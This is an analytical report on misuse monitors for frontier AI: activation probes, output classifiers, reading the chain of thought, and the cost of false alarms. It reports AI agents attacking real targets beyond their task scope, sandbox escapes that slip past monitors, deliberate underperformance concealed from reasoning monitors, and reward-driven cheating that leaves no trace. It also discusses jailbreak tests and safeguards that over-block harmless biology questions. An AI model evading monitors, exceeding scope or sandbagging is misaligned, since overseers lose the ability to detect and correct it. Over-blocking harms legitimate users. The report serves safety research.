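The 2025 and January 2026 tests all concerned weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes the same two stages for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic, and the system then combines the probe's result with a trained language model's to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

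Several groups attacked these filters:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some agent tasks with several steps, but not reliably to complete long ones |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on a single task |
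| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working exploit of a Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

The UK institute got furthest, as it had with OpenAI's models. It was still testing when Fable 5 came out, and it cautions against comparing these safeguards with another company's based on how long it took. The public bounty was a weaker test of the filters than a real attack would be, because participants had no API access and couldn't go back a step after a block. They also attacked Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic had to train a separate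 one for Opus 4.8, and the two models' safeguards were similar but not identical.

The filters caught nearly all open attempts at dangerous work. On ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. An agent may get quite a lot done before a filter flags the attempt.

In June, Anthropic said it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The new filters also let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic did not change the biology safeguards.

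### Google's probes on the prompt

Google also uses activation probes against cyber misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. They studied only probes that judge the user's input, and focused mostly on the problem of very long prompts.

A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens sits inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code, and each harmful token scores 1 and every other token 0. The average is then about 0.00006, which is too low to reveal the request. In the tests, a probe of this type missed 99.1% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues got much better results by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average, which would be 1 in the example. The probe they selected missed 3.0%.

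They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to act as a classifier:

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
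| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well as the language model on plain requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It does much worse when the attacker builds up to the request gradually or disguises it, as a serious attacker would. Sending only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

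### Whether Anthropic's filters see extended thinking

Extended thinking is Anthropic's name for Claude's chain of thought. Claude models didn't have it yet when Sharma and colleagues published their design in January 2025, so the original output classifier processed only the answer. Anthropic's later descriptions don't specify whether extended thinking counts as part of the output. Both ASL-3 reports of May 2025 say that the classifiers monitor "inputs and outputs". Cunningham and colleagues write about exchanges between a user and an assistant, and about scoring tokens as the model produces them. The Fable 5 card describes the cyber filters with references to "all traffic" and internal activations.

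The filter probably scores the model's thinking as well as its answer. The model produces both token by token, so a filter that scores tokens as they appear could easily cover both. Anthropic also mentions that outside operators can see extended thinking text, and dangerous detail there would be just as harmful as in the answer.

A model deciding whether to refuse may well describe the danger in its thinking. A classifier trained on ordinary questions and answers could mistake that for harmful help and block a good refusal. Anthropic could avoid this by training the classifier on examples of thinking, but it doesn't mention any in its account of the training data.

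This uncertainty affects any comparison with monitors that read reasoning. In the January 2025 results there was no chain of thought to read, so they clearly show what a filter can do without one. The later results might include some benefit from reading the chain of thought, which makes them weaker evidence of what a filter can do with only prompts and answers.

Activation probes complicate the comparison further because a probe can draw on the model's reasoning even when it runs only on the answer. Each token of the answer depends on everything before it, including the chain of thought, so the activations behind a bland sentence in the answer may carry information from the earlier reasoning. If Claude had concluded in its thinking that the virologist's request looked like weapons work, a probe that ran only on the answer might still detect that.

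Such a probe has access to more than the text of the answer, so it isn't an output-only filter. Unlike a monitor that reads the reasoning, it produces a number with no explanation, so a reviewer can't check which part of the reasoning, if any, raised the score. It also responds only to patterns it learned to associate with harm from its training examples. How much reasoning it can draw on depends on when in the exchange it runs. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested run on the prompt, before Gemini starts reasoning.

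## Whether reading the reasoning catches more misuse

Reading the served model's chain of thought helps a monitor only if the text contains something useful that the prompt, the answer and the tool calls don't. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. The benefit of the reasoning is the difference in their accuracy. For a comparison with output-only filters, both monitors also need the answer:

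gain = accuracy(prompt, answer, reasoning) − accuracy(prompt, answer).

An ideal monitor would do at least as well with a model's reasoning as without it, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but the extra text may mislead a real monitor. The gain also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

### What the reasoning could add

If the virologist asks a series of questions about the virus that will not grow, the model may write in its reasoning that some of them go beyond what a vaccine project would need. This gives the monitor an interpretation of what the user wants. The model is often more capable than the monitor, so its reasoning may include something the monitor would otherwise miss.

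But the model's only information about the virologist comes from their conversations. If the monitor reads the same conversations, the model's reasoning adds no new evidence about whether the virologist is honest. An ideal monitor would therefore gain nothing from the reasoning, though a weaker one might benefit from an interpretation it couldn't have reached itself.

The reasoning can also reveal a plan before the model answers or issues a command, so a monitor that reads it can give earlier warning even if it doesn't catch more misuse overall.

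Sometimes the reasoning contains harmful detail that the answer leaves out, for example when a model works through a dangerous procedure and then refuses. That detail does no direct harm unless someone sees the reasoning, such as through a leaked summary.

The argument for reading the reasoning is stronger when the answer is hard to interpret. Anthropic's exchange classifier also reads the prompt for this reason. If the prompt doesn't make the meaning clear, the reasoning might, since the model often works out what it is going to say in plainer language first. A monitor that reads the reasoning could then catch an answer that is useful to an attacker but that an output filter wouldn't recognise as harmful.

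### Biological advice

Dangerous information can help an attacker only if it reaches them. If a monitor is meant to detect that information, reading the reasoning would add nothing to a perfect output filter. But OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6, which checked both prompts and generations, missed 5.2% of the harmful biology cases in its test. If "generations" excluded the chain of thought, reading it could have raised recall on that test by at most 5.2 percentage points.

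*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and its answer differ in safety. The researchers gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, from seven public collections that include harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two language models acted as judges, scoring every chain of thought and every answer from 1 to 5 (most severe) on twenty safety principles. Li and colleagues counted a chain of thought or an answer as unsafe if the judges' average score reached 4 on any principle.

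The results for six of the models show the range:

| Model | Unsafe reasoning, safe answer | Safe reasoning, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Gemini-Flash-3 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

A monitor that read only the reasoning would tend to miss the cases in the last column, where an unsafe answer follows safe-looking reasoning. An output filter could catch them. These cases were more common than the reverse in 6 of the 15 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, gave about 45 unsafe answers after safe-looking reasoning and about 33 safe answers after unsafe reasoning. When another model received a request set in a video game, its reasoning kept to the fictional setting, but its answer included instructions for real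 weapons.

Li and colleagues conclude that checking only the answer misses harmful content, because on average the reasoning scored as more harmful than the answer for every model. They are right if users, logs or other tools receive the reasoning. If the reasoning stays hidden, an output filter lets nothing harmful through by ignoring it, and a monitor that blocked exchanges for harmful reasoning alone would withhold safe answers.

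The study can't show whether reading the reasoning helps when answers are hard to interpret. Its judges labelled answers unsafe by scoring the answers themselves, so the study would miss harmful answers that the judges didn't recognise. It also covers many kinds of harm, from misinformation to discrimination, and doesn't report biological weapons separately. It does measure harmful responses to users' requests, which are much closer to misuse than to misalignment.

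Reasoning might still let a monitor act sooner. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether a monitor could predict from the chain of thought that a model was about to comply with a harmful request. It compared an activation probe, applied after each sentence of reasoning, with monitors that read the text. The table gives F1 scores for one small open model, s1.1-7B, on three collections of harmful requests. The scores measure how well a monitor identified the safe responses, which were usually the minority.

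| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Text classifier trained for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier reading the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Activation probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The text monitors did badly partly because the reasoning often contradicted the response. In one example, the model reasoned that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions. In others, it discussed harmful material in its reasoning, then refused. A classifier that treats harmful reasoning as a sign of a harmful answer gets both kinds of case wrong. Seven computer science graduate students had the same trouble and scored below the probe on a smaller test. Those who had studied labelled examples did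 worse than those who hadn't.

On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had the higher F1, but a text classifier scored better on a standard measure of how well a monitor ranks cases (61.1 against 54.2). Reading the activations is probably better than reading the text for this task, but the size of the advantage depends on the model and the measure.

Chan and colleagues also tested the probe on unfinished reasoning. Its F1 rose from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it, and the probe needed about half of the reasoning to be reliable. The score of 50 suggests that the prompt already contained much of the evidence. Such a monitor could stop some harmful answers before the model started writing them.

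Chan and colleagues studied misuse, but their results don't show that reading a model's reasoning catches more of it. An automated evaluator read each response to decide whether it was harmful, so an output filter would have had the text that the evaluator used, and they didn't include such a filter in the comparison. The models had also been trained to reason without further safety training, and they complied with harmful requests far more often than a deployed frontier model would. Reasoning that contradicts the answer may be more or less common in models that have learned to refuse properly.

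For biological advice, the evidence that reading the reasoning catches misuse earlier is stronger than the evidence that it catches more misuse. Reading the reasoning might help with the answers that are hardest to interpret, but neither study measured that.

### Cyber agents

A cyber agent can do damage without giving the user any dangerous text, so a monitor that reads its reasoning is best compared with one that reads its commands and their results. The argument that anything harmful must appear in the output then applies to the agent's actions, because it can't break into a server without sending it something. But individual commands are often ambiguous. When the administrator's agent checked a twelfth server, which wasn't in the inventory, only its reasoning recorded that the server seemed to belong to a supplier.

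In July 2026, during the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests, a Claude Mythos agent attacked a real open-source project that it had mistakenly connected with the test. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent's reasoning shows that it first ruled out anything that would cause real-world harm. It later acknowledged that the consequences were real, and carried on. The model that summarises Claude's reasoning apparently refused to summarise one passage because it described deceiving people and compromising accounts. A monitor looking for that plan could have found it in the reasoning.

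The agent's justifications were much less reliable. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes follow-up experiments in which Mythos 5 agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Despite evidence that its targets were real, it wrongly concluded that they were simulated. A monitor shouldn't assume that such justifications are true, and should give more weight to a plan to attack.

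Mentioning a boundary isn't good evidence that a model will respect it, either. The institute ran simulated cyber tests on GPT-6 Astra. In a subset of runs chosen because violations were more likely, the model considered the scope of its task every time but still often attacked targets outside it. A monitor would have to follow the reasoning to its conclusion, because careful and careless runs may both discuss what the agent is allowed to do.

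OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) provides the most direct comparison of reasoning with actions. In its tests, one model performs a task and a second model answers a question about what the first one did. The second model sees the task's inputs along with the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or all of these. The researchers then compare its answer with a known label. The tests are of three kinds:

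- A researcher changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solution paths, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- The model's output has a property that researchers can check, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to detect it.

The score is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything. On average, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and outputs, and longer chains of thought generally made detection easier. OpenAI found the same pattern when it ran an updated version of these tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports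 much lower scores for action-only monitors on two small models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters.

These results are good evidence that reasoning contains information that actions don't. But detecting that a hint influenced an answer is very different from detecting an attack. Only the last kind of test is about detecting bad behaviour, and even there the bad behaviour is the model's own.

Reading the reasoning may offer only a small advantage in catching severe misbehaviour. OpenAI says its evaluations indicate that highly destructive actions would often be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without the chain of thought. The reasoning is most useful when a bad result could be an honest mistake. OpenAI gives the example of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. A poor result looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or didn't try.

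When OpenAI told models to secretly sabotage its systems during an ordinary coding task, monitors with access to the models' actions did much better than monitors with only the reasoning. A sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. The live monitoring system was less reliable and sometimes gave an incident too low a priority to page the security team. In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. The full-record monitor caught every successful attack. The reasoning-only monitor also caught them all at first, but missed some once OpenAI told the model that such a monitor was present.

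All of these agent tests measured misalignment. The harmful aim was usually the model's own, or came from an instruction that OpenAI removed from the record before the monitor read it. By contrast, a user who asks an agent to attack a hospital states the aim in the conversation, where any monitor can read it. If an attacker instead splits a campaign into small, innocent-looking requests, they may give neither the model nor the monitor any sign of the aim, in which case the model's reasoning can't reveal it.

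Reading the reasoning is likely to help most in catching misuse when the request is vague but the model works out where the task is heading. The reasoning might show that an agent has recognised credentials as stolen, or that a target doesn't match the user's description, but it would not show whether a penetration tester has a contract.

Reading the reasoning could help more in cyber than in biology, because OpenAI's misuse system for GPT-5.6 missed far more of the harmful cases in its cyber test. If it caught, hypothetically, a quarter of those misses, recall would rise from 80.6% to about 85%. A developer would need to know how much misuse a reasoning-reading monitor actually catches among the cases missed by a monitor of prompts, actions and outputs, but none of these comparisons measured that.

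### Why the advantage may shrink

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that for monitoring to work, the chain of thought must contain the incriminating part of any reasoning that a harmful action requires, in a form the monitor can read. This condition can fail if models learn to do more without writing anything down, or if what they write becomes less informative. OpenAI's newest models show signs of both.

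| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions in the UK institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance detected from the reasoning, when OpenAI told the model to conceal it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

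The first two rows measure controllability, OpenAI's term for how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. A controllable model's reasoning is weaker evidence because the model could be hiding something. Controllability also matters for misuse, because the person the monitor is trying to catch is the one instructing the model and could ask it to shape its reasoning.

The rise in controllability was sudden. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the study OpenAI published when it introduced the controllability measure with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Most models in that study followed instructions about controlling their reasoning less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning made them much worse at it. Astra's controllability instead rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, and has found that the rise correlates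 with the model's growing ability to work without written reasoning.

The minutes in the third row are estimates of how long the problems would take a strong human competitor. Astra reached about 40 minutes in the institute's December results, and no earlier model the institute had tested exceeded about 6, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a task needs no written reasoning, a monitor may have only the prompt, actions and answer to read. OpenAI says it has no current plans to let users turn off Astra's reasoning, but the model already writes empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than Sol does.

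In tests where nobody asked the models to hide anything, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. The gap narrowed when both models wrote longer reasoning, which suggests that brevity explains most of it. In two groups of tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, Astra's reasoning was less informative even when it was as long as Sol's. Monitors with the full record also did worse on Astra overall.

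Action-only monitors, by contrast, did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement is real, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. But in one test the score rose only because Astra was worse at concealing what it had done, and OpenAI attributes some other differences to monitor errors. These results don't show that monitoring actions can now replace monitoring reasoning.

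The UK institute's results, however, suggest that actions may also be becoming less informative to monitors. In a weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. If actions are becoming less informative, reasoning could keep its relative advantage while both kinds of monitor get worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had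 expected.

OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade a monitor. These results show what Astra can do, but they don't measure how often it evades monitors in ordinary use. The UK institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors, and it warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training.

OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. It asked the model to secretly solve difficult maths problems, which took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while writing software. A monitor looking for unrelated maths in the full record always detected the work. OpenAI tested only one kind of task, so the result is weaker evidence about hidden planning in general.

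If it does generalise, the decline should affect easy tasks before hard ones. A model can give biological advice it already knows with little or no reasoning, so reading the chain of thought may soon help a monitor very little there. Developing an exploit over hundreds of steps probably still requires a lot of written reasoning. The difference between the two domains could therefore grow, at least until models can also do long technical tasks without writing much down.

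### What happens if developers train against the monitor

A developer with a working reasoning-reading monitor has an obvious next idea, which is to use its flags in training and penalise the model whenever the monitor objects. The reward might then be

reward = task score − penalty × chance of a flag.

Suppose the penalty is 1, and the model can complete a hard coding task only by cheating. These invented numbers show what training would favour:

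| What the model does | Task score | Chance of a flag | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt and partly succeeds | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The penalty discourages open cheating, but cheating that leaves no trace in the reasoning still earns the highest reward, so reinforcement learning strengthens it. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. If some of its attempts happen to use vaguer language and escape the penalty, training will make such language more common. The monitor will then report fewer problems, and the penalty will appear to have worked even if the model still cheats.

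The same could happen with misuse. If a model is rewarded for helping users and penalized when its reasoning mentions weapons, it may learn to refuse dangerous requests. It may also learn to help with borderline requests without first reasoning in writing about whether they are dangerous. That would be worse than no penalty, because the model might also lose the step in which it notices the danger.

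OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra's chain of thought. Astra's decline may therefore show that reasoning can become less informative without training against a monitor, and it is not evidence that such training caused the problem. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, since rewarding good answers or brevity could also change how a model reasons.

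Blocking answers with a monitor doesn't create this pressure by itself, because the deployed model isn't trained on the blocks. The risk begins when the developer trains the model on flagged conversations and grades the reasoning in them. Grading only the answers is safer, although it could still put some pressure on the reasoning.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, one model's reasoning became a much worse guide to whether its answers were safe. They used a method that adjusts a model's activations when they resemble those from unsafe examples, rather than training against a monitor. With MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, the number of unsafe chains of thought on 2,000 prompts fell by 77%, from 237 to 54, but unsafe answers fell only from 212 to 161. At least 107 of those 161 answers must therefore have followed reasoning that the judges considered safe. With another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,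 unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers both fell by about 44%, so the method doesn't always reduce one more than the other.

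## What false alarms cost

Suppose a company runs a misuse monitor on 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and the false positive rate is optimistic. The monitor would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

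### Why precision falls when harm is rare

Precision in this example is about 0.9%, but the number of false alarms for each catch is often easier to picture. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and harmful share of traffic *p* (here 0.00001),

false alarms per catch = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*rp*) = (1 − precision) / precision.

Here it is about 111. Perfect recall would hardly help, since it would find ten more harmful conversations and leave the 10,000 false alarms in place. Precision depends much more on the false positive rate:

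| False positive rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 1,111 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 111 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 1.1 | 47% |

For half of its flags to be right, the monitor could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic's probe-based design flagged 0.05% of ordinary requests, which would come to 5,000 in 10 million. The true share of harmful traffic is unknown. If it were ten times higher than in the example, there would be about 11 false alarms for each harmful conversation caught, instead of 111.

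### What the published precision figures leave out

OpenAI's published precision figures look far better than this. The biology monitor's precision of 64.7% means about 0.5 false alarms per correct flag. The cyber monitor raises about 1.7 false alarms per correct flag on prompts (37.1% precision) and 3.1 on responses (24.1%).

All three figures come from deliberately hard test sets. These sets presumably contain a higher share of harmful cases than production traffic, which makes precision look better, but their harmless cases are also trickier, which makes it look worse. If a third of the biology test cases were harmful, the monitor must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 10 million ordinary conversations would produce 2.3 million false alarms. The cyber monitor's real number can't be close to that, because OpenAI expected its cyber safeguards to affect only "a very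 small portion of traffic". Nobody outside the company can tell which effect on precision is larger without knowing both the harmful share and the false positive rate in production.

Precision also accounts only for mistakes in applying the policy. OpenAI's policy restricts detailed help with the virologist's vaccine, so a monitor with perfect precision would still block that help.

### How reading the reasoning could change the count

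The served model's chain of thought may help a monitor clear a legitimate request. When the administrator's agent checks a dozen servers for outdated software, a monitor that reads only the commands might mistake this for reconnaissance. The reasoning might indicate that the addresses came from the company's own inventory and that the aim is to decide what to patch.

Monitoring a model's reasoning could also cause new false alarms, if the monitor reacts to the model describing the danger in a request it is about to refuse. Such a mistake might add a strike to the account of a user who received nothing harmful.

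Even a low rate of such errors could cancel the benefit. In the hypothetical example, clearing 30% of the false alarms would remove 3,000, but if the reasoning set off the monitor in 0.05% of the harmless conversations, that would add about 5,000.

Laboratory results from Chan and colleagues and from Li and colleagues suggest that the second problem is real, but neither study measured how many legitimate requests a monitor would clear by reading the model's reasoning.

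There appear to be no measurements from deployment of how access to the served model's reasoning changes a misuse monitor's false positive rate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published rates for the same monitor with and without that reasoning. The ChatGPT agent card says a monitor that reads the reasoning can take the model's intent into account, but it gives no figures.

Using the model's reasoning to clear requests may also cause the monitor to miss more attacks, because if an attacker's cover story works on the model, the reasoning will probably repeat it. A developer would therefore have to measure missed attacks and false alarms together.

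### Biologists and the launch of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented false alarms come from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. It expected many false positives but chose this over delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

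Users complained immediately. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" set off the filter. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker model. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

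Some blocks have a cause the user can't see. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. This could explain some blocks on innocent messages, though the user who typed "hello!" said the session contained no code, file reads or tool calls.

Anecdotes don't show how often this happened. A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 5 harmless questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions:

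| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Each subject had only 15 questions, so the rates are rough, and the difference between school biology and virology could be chance. But the overall pattern is much too strong to be chance, and it matches Anthropic's account of a deliberately broad filter.

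In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least 85% of the switches at launch were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard, or at least 5.7 for every justified one.

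The correction helped patients, students and clinicians more than research biologists. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Because Anthropic intends these blocks, its count of false positives doesn't include the work virologists lose to them.

### Security researchers and developers

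Before Fable 5, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had received a weaker model without knowing it. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user says the agent became slower and started to feel different one afternoon in February. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. By the time access to GPT-5.3-Codex returned, the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity".

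These posts are weak evidence of how common the problem was, and they don't show what triggered the monitor. But OpenAI acknowledged that the system might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. At the time, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users when the system rerouted them, though OpenAI promised to add notices to its other products within days.

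The disruption from a false alarm also depends on whether the system restricts a request or an account. If a developer spends an hour debugging a network scanner and that triggers a false alarm, an account restriction also affects the week they then spend on a payroll system. OpenAI said in February that it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

A wrong flag can affect even more people in the API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its High and Critical cyber models. If a developer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the flagged user, after human review and warnings. Customers who want access back before a seven-day period ends have to contact support.

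Automated work is especially vulnerable to false alarms. In the pseudonymous Fable 5 test, a block appeared as a hard error, which could stop both the agent that received it and the larger job that had started that agent.

Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards, released with Fable 5.1 in September, produce 60% fewer false positives than the earlier ones. Part of the reduction comes from allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards restricted. This rule change helps those users as much as better detection would, but because of it, the 60% figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier became.

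### The reviewers' workload

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 10,090 flags in the invented case, the work would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, and would turn up one harmful conversation every 19 hours. OpenAI calls this a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem.

An automated second check could make the queue manageable. If it removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags, about 585 flags would remain, which would take just under 100 hours to review. Precision would rise to about 15%, but the check would wrongly dismiss four or five harmful conversations. OpenAI takes a similar approach with Codex sessions, using automated analysis and reserving manual review for certain high-risk cases.

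Even a careful investigation may not settle whether a flag was right. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the researchers had concealed their locations and the purpose of their work. One of them wanted help with a grant proposal for modified-virus research that could have had a legitimate purpose.

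Anthropic couldn't determine whether the researchers meant harm, but closed the accounts because the case involved both sensitive work and concealment. The decision seems reasonable, but it can't be counted as either a catch or a false alarm. Cases like this would make it hard for a company to calculate its precision in production even if it investigated every flag.

### Choosing what a flag does

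A company can make false alarms less costly without making them rarer, by choosing a milder response:

| Response | Example | What a wrong flag costs the user | What a correct flag prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | OpenAI's biology monitor | The answer | Harm from that answer |
| Safer answer | GPT-6 Astra's stricter setting for high-risk accounts | Practical detail | Harm that depends on the detail |
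| Rerouting | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, or Claude Fable 5 to an Opus model | Some quality, and time if there is no notice | Only what the weaker model can't do |
| Review | Deeper analysis of flagged Codex sessions | Some privacy, and possibly nothing else | Later misuse, if reviewers act in time |
| Suspension or ban | Anthropic's closure of the scientists' accounts | All access, sometimes for a whole organisation | Further misuse from that account |

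Rerouting refused questions to a second model preserves much of the first model's value for honest users. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top on benchmarks where Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but much lower where testers counted refusals as failures.

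The user may still notice the switch. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and if they do, the original request may trigger another switch. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves, or the request stops.

False alarms can also cost users money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything, and charges separately for the Opus answer. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Cyber requests blocked at the same point are free.

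Users who aren't told they have been given a weaker model may blame their own work for the poor result, and have no reason to report a false alarm. Anthropic faced this objection because it initially hid Fable 5's limits on another sensitive area, the development of advanced language models. It apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the limits visible.

Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model carries a security risk because attackers get answers too. It is safe only while the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help, so a company has to reconsider rerouting whenever it upgrades that model. Blocking is easier to justify when one answer could do great harm, while rerouting is easier to justify when most flags are wrong and the weaker model is safe.

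### What trusted access asks of users

Trusted access lets some honest users avoid false alarms by proving who they are. If half of the 10,000 false alarms in the invented case fell on people who could do this, verification could remove 5,000 of them. Precision would rise only from 0.9% to about 1.8%, but 5,000 more conversations would go ahead.

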